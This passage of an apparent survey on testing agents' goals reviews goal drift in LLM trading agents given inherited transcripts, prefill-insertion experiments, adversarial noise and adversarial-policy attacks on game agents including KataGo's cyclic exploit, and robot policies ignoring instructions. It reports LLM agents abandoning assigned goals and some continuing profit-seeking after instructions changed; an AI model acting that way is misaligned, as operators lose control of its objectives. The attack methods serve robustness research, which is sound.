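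Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Across models, failing to sell the old shares was more common than buying more of them. The researchers then had each model continue the other's transcript. GPT-4o mini stayed closer to the goal when continuing Claude's transcript, and Claude bought some wrong shares when continuing GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

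Two further experiments tested possible causes of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with a single token, repeated to the same length, produced much less drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions isn't the main explanation. Replacing the model's past replies and tool calls with random strings made it drift more as the number of examples grew. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier turns, even when the pattern is meaningless. It also shows that a model can inherit drift without adopting a goal, because random strings don't serve one.

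Menon and colleagues repeated the swap in 2026 with newer models. All of the models stuck to the profit goal for 30 steps when working on their own, despite messages urging them to care about emissions. The results differed when they continued a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Every model continued the same 30-step transcript, so the ranking might differ with another transcript.

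The drift score needs careful reading. It is

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in shares that serve the stated goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in shares that don't. When the fund is fully invested, this is just the fraction in the wrong shares. Suppose a model inherits 100 in wrong shares, receives 20 each quarter, and puts all of it into the right ones. After ten quarters it still scores $100/300\approx 0.33$, although every purchase it made was correct.

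Something similar happened in a harder version, where the newer models took over ten steps after a 32-step temporary goal had ended. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the old shares. Menon and colleagues count keeping those shares as drift because the instructions told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When the researchers omitted that requirement, GPT-5-mini, which otherwise recovered fully, also struggled. For some models, then, part of the apparent drift may reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

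In an emergency-room simulation, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first in a queue, nearly all the models recovered from an inherited drift. The researchers think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. A queue may also be easier to correct because a model can reorder it in one step and doesn't have to sell anything.

### Separating the state from the record

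An inherited portfolio and an inherited transcript can each cause drift, and the swap experiments change both. A tester could separate them by giving one successor the drifted transcript with a clean portfolio, and another the bad portfolio with a neutral note saying that a previous manager had left it. If only the transcript caused drift, imitation would be the more likely explanation, whereas if only the portfolio did, the model probably just failed to sell the holdings it inherited.

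*Handoff Debt* (2026) uses a design of this kind for coding agents. A successor agent takes over a half-finished repository, and the researchers keep the code the same while varying how much of the predecessor's record the successor receives. They measure effort as well as success, because a strong successor without the record may still solve the task, but only after working out again what the predecessor had done.

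A good record doesn't ensure that the model uses it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes a task in which the previous agent had already updated an order's delivery address and only a final report remained. One successor, Qwen, updated the address again and never sent the report, although it had the record of the update. Such repetition was rare. Among 19 tasks where the record clearly showed the completed update, this was the only one in which any model repeated it, and two models did.

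An agent's record of the episode can also contradict the new state. If a tester secretly moves the coin behind an agent with memory, the agent may go to where it last saw the coin even though its goal hasn't changed. The contradiction would drop out of the four-frame Amidar agent's input almost at once, but it can stay in a language model's transcript for the whole episode. Xu and colleagues' AgentPerturb creates a similar conflict on purpose by corrupting the carried-over context. Tappler and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, reduce the problem by replaying real actions until the environment reaches the test state. The agent then needs the matching history too, or it will have no memory of how it got there.

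Replaying actions from the start also rules out unreachable states. Witty and colleagues' agent did consistently worse on the unreachable boards than in the off-policy states. A tester who starts with unreachable states may therefore see only brittleness, so it makes sense to try reachable ones first. If the agent pursues the same goal from reachable states and fails only on constructed boards, the failure is weak evidence about its goal.

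### A history the model did not write

A model may recognize that someone else wrote its past turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with trivial preferences on which each model gave stable answers, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's turn, then observed whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether it said, when asked, that the text wasn't its own.

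Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. But recognizing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate, and the model did one without the other in 32% to 40% of trials. Mismatched writing style mainly affected recognition, while mismatched preferences mainly affected resistance. A model that corrects a drifted transcript may therefore be returning to its own inclinations, whether or not it has noticed that some of the text isn't its own.

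The problem can be larger with transcripts of serious misbehaviour, which a well-behaved model would hardly ever produce. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them when asked whether it had written them. That test had no control, because the researchers couldn't easily get the model to write such transcripts itself, and asking about authorship probably prompted some of the denials. In a separate test with ordinary conversations, models that were only asked to continue almost never remarked on a replaced turn. Models can also disown text they did write, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its own successful coding transcripts.

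A useful control for a drift experiment would be a transcript of the same length and format, written by the same foreign model, in which that model never strays from the goal. If the successor behaves well after that transcript but not after the drifted one, foreign authorship alone can't explain the difference. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model continue from its own history. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit.

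Starting an agent from a history written by another model may matter less when the history is ordinary and the two models are closely related. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply in real conversations begun by GPT-5.2 and in ones it had begun itself. With everything else realistic, using GPT-5.2's conversations would have made the worst estimate wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Each test covered only a single reply, so it couldn't show whether a small effect of the other model's history would grow over a long task.

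## Changing what the agent observes

Some observation edits add noise that an algorithm optimized to make the agent err. Others change how a scene looks, for example by dimming the lights, but not what the agent should do. A cue conflict separates two features that both marked the goal in training, so the agent must follow one or the other. Only cue conflicts test the agent's goals directly, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how the agent responds to a change in appearance alone.

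### Noise optimized to cause errors

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the formal version, in which the agent would normally see the true state $s$. An attacker $g$ swaps in a nearby state $\bar s$, and the frozen policy $\pi$ acts on that instead. Its behaviour in the true state becomes

$$\pi_g(a\mid s)=\sum_{\bar s} g(\bar s\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid \bar s).$$

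As with any observation edit, the environment still moves on from the true state $s$, not from the edited observation $\bar s$. The attacker chooses $g$ to minimize the expected total reward while keeping $\bar s$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $s$.

Finding the best $g$ over whole episodes is hard, so early attacks borrowed a shortcut from image classification, the fast gradient sign method. It adds to each image $x$ the noise

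$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for its output, and $J$ measures how far the policy is from putting all its weight on its favourite action. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make that action less likely, and the attack shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction.

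Huang, Papernot and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), using policies trained on four Atari games with three algorithms. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so they couldn't record a change that small. Noise computed on one policy also harmed others trained on the same game, though usually less.

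*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared optimized noise with random noise in Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while optimized noise harmed it at much lower levels. Adding noise to about 120 frames per episode, when the agent's network predicted a high return, did far more damage than adding it to 125 evenly spaced frames.

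A fall in score under this attack is weak evidence about an agent's goals. The attack pushes the policy away from whichever action it favours, which would hurt an agent with the intended goal as much as one with a proxy goal. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the attack could change a few pixels by a lot, and it drew a fake ball below the real one. The agent missed the real ball and lost the point, but a good player who trusted that picture might have missed it too.

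Purposeful behaviour under attack isn't much better evidence of an agent's own goals. Qiaoben and colleagues first train a separate policy to earn the lowest reward it can, then compute noise that makes the victim imitate that policy. The victim may then travel efficiently to the worst place in the environment. That could meet Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization, even though the attacker chose the destination. The result matters for security because it shows that someone can steer the victim, but it doesn't show where the victim would go by itself. In a shared game, an opponent may be able to steer it just by moving oddly.

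### Robustness to noise and to ordinary changes

Developers can train a policy to withstand small optimized noise. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies from two such methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, against changes that require no knowledge of the policy, such as brighter images, blur, slight rotation and shifts of a pixel or two. The measure of damage was

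$$I=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\min}},$$

so 0 means no effect and 1 means total collapse.

Policies with ordinary training were already fragile. In the game BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997. But when Korkmaz gradually varied the brightness, the ordinary policy was almost unaffected across a wide range in which the policy trained against optimized noise collapsed. Korkmaz's explanation is that this noise mostly alters fine detail in the image, and training against it leaves a policy more exposed to broad changes such as brightness.

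The evidence is more mixed than that result suggests. At the fixed settings Korkmaz used to compare training methods, most of the changes ruined every policy, so those tests can't distinguish the methods. Blur in BankHeist gave the opposite result, with an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary policy and 0.003 on the SA-DDQN policy. The impact on the policy trained with RADIAL, which serves the same purpose as SA-DDQN, was 0.985. A developer's assurance that a policy is "robust" is therefore a poor substitute for testing that policy against the specific change.

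### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues built the best-known cue conflict in this literature. They trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that its location couldn't serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. Excluding mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time ($n=102$).

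The agent could evidently still find its way through a maze, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner, and colour seems to have guided it more than shape. But training had rewarded it only for reaching something that was both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that going to the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. We also can't tell from this choice whether the agent pursues yellow things or pursues the old target and mistakes the gem for it.

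A less obvious problem with the 89% is that the agent can't always see both objects, so 50% is the wrong baseline. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent sees it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that, in a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only 20% of the time. Suppose an agent with no preference goes to the visible object when there is only one, and otherwise reaches either equally often. It would reach the gem in $0.5+(0.8-0.5)/2=65\%$ of levels. The observed 89% is well above that, so the preference for colour is probably real.

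Ramanauskas and Şimşek then rebuilt the test with small mazes, no dead ends and objects that stay visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, and ran each on 1,000 test levels. An agent walking to one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated an 80% choice rate as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

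Many of these agents more likely chose the green line for its colour than for its shape. A tester who had run only the green version might have concluded the opposite. The network receives the picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent that learned to detect the yellow line through the green channel will respond just as strongly to a green line, while one that relied on the red channel will favour the gem. On black backgrounds, the agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line.

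Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A simple goal, such as "get yellow things", inferred from a single cue conflict on a single trained agent may therefore not predict behaviour with another colour or in another training run.

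### Cameras, lighting and wording

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket, and many policies now succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes one aspect of these tasks at a time to create a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks.

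The table below gives success rates from that benchmark. It also includes newer policies: the one from *ΔWAM* (2026), MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and w²VLA from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. "Rewording" means a new phrasing of the same task.

| Policy | Camera view | Lighting | Background texture | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
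| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 23.0% |
| π0 | 13.8% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 58.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 79.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on varied scenes | 92.8% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 85.8% |
| w²VLA | 9.8% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 80.1% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 86.8% | not given | 91.2% |

Moving the camera changes the picture but not the arm movements the task requires. So when w²VLA drops to 9.8%, it probably can't turn the new view into the right movements, whatever it was trying to fetch. Extra training greatly improved OpenVLA-OFT, to 92.8%, but the training camera angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, so this result is weak evidence that it could handle an entirely new view.

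Some robots score well under odd lighting because they carry a second camera on the wrist, where the close-up view changes less. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. With both cameras black, success rates fell almost to zero.

Failures caused by changing what the agent observes also need different fixes from failures caused by changing the environment itself. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives a robot policy a structured demonstration of the task to consult. This raised success by 23.5 points over a similar policy when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 points when the objects moved, because the demonstration then described the wrong layout.

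The rewording column is the hardest to interpret. A policy might score 91.2% because it understands many phrasings or because it barely uses the instruction. In w²VLA, a separate planner interprets the instruction first, so new phrasings never reach the part that moves the arm. To find out whether a policy uses its instruction, the tester has to change what the instruction asks for.

### New instruction, same movement

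When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. When they asked policies for a different item in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies usually fetched the original item. One policy was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup. The researchers concluded that models tend to "ignore language instructions completely".

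In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same with instructions such as "xxx", which left the arm's path nearly unchanged. They also edited the scene. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup, and when they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air.

Later work shows that "completely" was too strong. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object. LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for ten different tasks, so the image doesn't show which task the robot should do, and the policy completed the newly requested task in 97% of episodes. In LIBERO-Object, each layout is paired with one target, and the policy completed the new task in at most 1% of episodes. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0% respectively,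 so the same weights can follow instructions in one setting and disregard them in another.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of swap on four newer policies, including two that they also tested on physical robots. Every alternative target was visible and within reach.

| Policy and setting | Completes the new task | Completes the original task | Study |
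|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 0–1% | 97–100% | Xie and Alanwar |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 28% | 30% | Xie and Alanwar |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 11.5% | 69.5% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 90.9% | Jiang and colleagues |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 0% | 95.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 84.4% | Jiang and colleagues |
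| π0.5, physical robot | 5.8% | 74.2% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 3.3% | 90.8% | Jiang and colleagues |

The two results for π0.5 differ a lot, possibly because of differences in fine-tuning, so a result for one version may not carry over to another with the same name. In Xie and Alanwar's runs, π0.5 completed neither task 42% of the time, so the policy looks more disrupted by the conflict than firmly set on the old target.

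GR00T N1.7 gives the clearest evidence that a policy can depend on language without using it to choose the target. With its usual instructions, it succeeded 98.5% of the time on LIBERO-Object. It did the original task 94.4% of the time when random nouns replaced the object names, and 90.9% of the time when the instruction was a valid request for another item. An unrelated random sentence cut this to 52.8%. The policy seems to need something that resembles a normal instruction, while the scene largely determines which object it picks up.

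Jiang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the requested object from the internal activity of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, with nearly perfect accuracy. This accuracy is unsurprising because the classifiers used activity at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. The result shows that the policy doesn't lose the name entirely, but the part that controls the arm may still make little use of it.

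### Why the scene wins

*APT* (2026) attributes the problem to an imbalance in the training data. A recorded movement of $T$ steps supplies $T$ image-action pairs but only one instruction, so a policy gets far more practice at linking images to actions than at linking instructions to actions. If the image already identifies the task, the instruction doesn't improve the predictions. For example, *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

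An experiment by Xie and Alanwar suggests that testers cannot predict proxies from such patterns in the data. They fine-tuned a policy on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every training image. Each colour identified one task, so the square was as reliable a guide as the instruction. When the two conflicted in the test, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy that had never seen the squares. Xie and Alanwar think the base model could already use instructions well enough to fit the data, so it did not need to learn to use the squares. Testers can use a perfect correlation in the training data to choose which conflict to test, but not to predict which cue the policy will follow.

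### What the unchanged movement implies about the goal

A robot that picks up the soup when asked for butter may have the goal of getting soup, or it may be heading for a familiar place or repeating a familiar movement. Swapping the instruction doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the soup is still in its usual place and the usual movement still reaches it.

Editing the scene helps show what a policy is tracking. The policy that closed its gripper on empty air was clearly not tracking the salad dressing, and five of the six policies in Zhang and colleagues' object swaps behaved similarly. Such policies are better described as going to the usual place than as getting the usual object.

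Going to the usual place is a goal, rather than only a habit, if the arm can get there from elsewhere. When Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 31.9%, which suggests a habit, or at least a fragile skill. The policy in *ΔWAM* succeeded 96.2% of the time after such changes, so it would be a much better subject for a test that combines a new starting pose with a request for a different object. If it still reached the old object's location by a new path, that would be good evidence of a stable disposition to go there.

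Even then, the policy might be unable to do what the new instruction asks. Jiang and colleagues note that every object in LIBERO-Object also appears in the training data, but the policy may never have practised reaching for the butter in that spot. A useful control would remove the soup and ask for the butter again. If the arm now fetches the butter, the policy already had the skill and failed because the soup was there. If the arm reaches for the empty space where the soup was, we still don't know whether the policy has the skill.

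*LA4VLA* (2026) reduces the role of skill by measuring only the direction of a short movement, such as left or down. It keeps the instruction fixed and either removes the image or substitutes a conflicting one. The test can then show which cue a policy follows without requiring it to complete a grasp.

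## Testing with adversarial opponents

When an agent shares its environment with another player, that player can choose legal moves that lead the agent into a mistake. The agent still sees the game accurately, because the other player can't add noise to its pixels. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to cause such mistakes in one fixed agent, called the victim.

Changing the opponent is an intervention on the dynamics, one of the five intervention points, because to the victim the opponent is part of the world that responds to its actions. But the physics and the rules of the game stay the same, and a good player should cope with any opponent who follows those rules.

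### Turning the victim into part of the environment

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, start with a game between an adversary $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$. The next state depends on both players' actions, so the transition function is $T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s')$. If both players learned at once, each would face an opponent that kept changing. Once the tester freezes the victim, its action is just a random draw from a fixed distribution $\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$. Averaging over that draw gives

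$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s').$$

The victim is now part of the dynamics, so the adversary has an ordinary single-player problem that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on. The adversary's reward also incorporates the victim's action. If the victim has a memory, its contents must be included in $s$. The adversary needs to play against the victim many times but doesn't need to see its network. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the adversary minimizes the victim's reward by maximizing its own.

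Testers can also find such failures without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, describes a method that searches for difficult starting positions in simulated football.

### The robot that wins lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent practises against versions of its opponent that are learning alongside it. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The team trained each adversary for only 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it only for winning.

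In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar behaviour alone would defeat the runner, using one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of the time in this game, so unfamiliar behaviour alone is not enough. In a penalty shootout between two robots, however, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so an adversary's win rate there should be compared with a much higher baseline.

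They also hid the opponent from the runner by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The opponent was still physically there and used the same policy as before.

| | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner doesn't see the opponent | 78% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see the normal blocker, so it evidently uses that information. When it couldn't see the adversary, it won 99% of the time, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. These wins also show that the runner could and did cross the line with the adversary on the ground in front of it, which makes a rival goal an unlikely explanation for its falls. The failure looks like brittleness triggered by a particular kind of observation.

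The researchers then recorded the activity in the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produced and used it to calculate how probable the activity was under other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activity, but the random opponent's was only slightly more probable. Because the random opponent hardly ever won, unusual activity can't be the whole reason the runner fell. In a sumo game between humanoids, even other normal opponents produced activity as improbable as the random one's. An alarm based on unusual activity would therefore go off for many harmless opponents too.

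In the sumo game, a player loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. A weakness in one trained agent may not exist in another that learned the same game by the same method.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. One trained against both did better, but it still lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They won by lying where the runner would trip over them, which suggests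 that the extra training removed the original confusion but left the runner with other weaknesses.

### Beating KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, is a better test. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then explores how the suggested moves might play out. The size of the search is measured in "visits", which are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

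In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against the Go program KataGo. Like KataGo, the adversaries search over possible moves, but they use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. A new adversary would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

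The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

When researchers repeated the attack against the patched KataGo, they found a more serious weakness. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then captures the whole ring of surrounding stones by enclosing it from outside. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, already much stronger than the best human players, this cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games without the patch and 95.7% with it. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of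 50 games at ten million, where a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

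### Attacks on defended versions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when that version used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

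Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The second was a Go program trained from scratch with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. They tried this because KataGo's network mostly combined information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it had learned a local test for whether a group was safe.

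The table gives the results, including those from Wang and colleagues for comparison. Every adversary used 600 visits, and the last column compares how much computation was used to train the adversary and the victim.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Attack | Adversary wins | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% | 10% |
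| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic, larger ring | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new adversary | 81% | 5% |
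| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, final adversary | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The transformer result rules out the old network design as the only cause of the weakness. The researchers trained the transformer only briefly, so the result isn't evidence that such attacks take little compute. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture.

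Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on and poorly against new ones. The variations hardly matter to a human player, since an amateur can defeat all the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a victim is safe. Three of the intermediate victims in the arms race looked fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them did badly. But the final adversary beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. An adversary's win rate shows that the victim is at least that exploitable, but another adversary may do better.

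The problem was still open in 2026. In a March interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the formerly troublesome positions correctly because he added many examples to its training. But rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for the training to cover, and nobody knows how to make the network reliable on them in general. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that these networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Given how the earlier transformer did, that improvement alone is no reason to think the cyclic attack has stopped working.

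### Does KataGo still want to win?

KataGo may let its ring die because it is trying to win but misjudges the position. Or it may have learned a different objective that nearly always led to winning in training, such as surrounding as much territory as possible.

The evidence mostly suggests that KataGo loses to adversarial opponents because it misjudges its position. In the games that Wang and colleagues examined, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly predicted a loss, often one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, adds that this estimate can stay high many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless. An agent that deliberately gave up the win for something else should have predicted a loss much earlier.

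This argument is stronger when KataGo searches. The search uses the estimated chance of winning to choose moves, so a wrong estimate directly explains a bad move. Without search, KataGo chooses from its network's suggested moves alone, and the estimate, a second output of the same network, plays no part in the choice. The estimate could therefore be high while the moves followed some other pattern.

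Wu's account of the error also fits misjudgement. A group that encloses two secure empty points, called eyes, can't be captured. Players can usually tell whether an eye is secure by looking at the four points diagonal to it, but this shortcut fails when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in KataGo's practice games, so learning the exception would have helped it little in training.

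Several further observations would help separate the two readings:

- **Correcting the estimate:** a tester could overwrite KataGo's estimates in ring positions with accurate ones. If it then rescued the ring, it had been trying to win all along. If it saw the loss coming and still neglected the ring, its objective would be in doubt.
- **Breaking the ring:** Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two boards that differed by one stone, only one of which had a closed ring. The activity diverged sharply in a few parts of a late layer. Letting KataGo play on from both boards would be a matched control. If it protected the group only when the ring was open, a general preference for territory or large groups would be a poor explanation.
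- **Offering the rival outcome elsewhere:** if KataGo's objective is territory, it should also choose extra territory over a certain win in ordinary positions without rings.

The early pass is a better candidate for a case where the agent learned a different objective. People usually agree to remove hopeless stones before they count the score, and by that count KataGo would probably have been ahead when it passed. An agent that had learned to win by that count would make the same mistake as one that had misjudged the computer score. To distinguish the two, a tester could check the agent's estimate of the result under the rules in force just before it passed. If the estimate was a loss and the agent passed anyway, it wasn't choosing its moves to win under those rules.

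This kind of test can't distinguish between two descriptions of KataGo's goal: winning and getting a high rating from its own network. KataGo searches for positions that the network rates highly, so its goal could be described either way. Both descriptions predict that it will neglect the ring when the rating is wrong and save it when someone corrects the rating. They would predict different behavior only if KataGo had some way to raise its ratings without improving its position.

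An adversary can also target an agent's beliefs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does this with networks that predict moves in board games. A probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, reconstructs the board as the network seems to represent it. One adversary picks the legal move that makes this reconstruction most wrong, and another picks the move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Random legal moves serve as a baseline. If the first adversary caused many more illegal replies than random play did, false beliefs about the board would be a plausible cause. However, the probe might read information that the network doesn't use to choose its moves.

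### Partners who sabotage the game

Attacks like these are harder to interpret in cooperative games, where both players receive the same reward. An adversary can lower the victim's reward just by not cooperating, and even a perfect victim would do no better. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games partly for this reason.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use "self-sabotage" to describe an adversary ruining its own reward along with the victim's. A small game like theirs shows the problem. The victim chooses left or right, and its partner chooses left, right or "block". Matching choices give both players 1, mismatched choices give both 0, and blocking gives both −1 whatever the victim does. An ordinary adversary always blocks, so the tester learns nothing about the victim.

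Their solution is to allow only rational adversaries, meaning those whose policy is the best response to at least one partner they might have had. With $U$ as the shared reward, the adversary's problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\alpha\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some partner }\pi',$$

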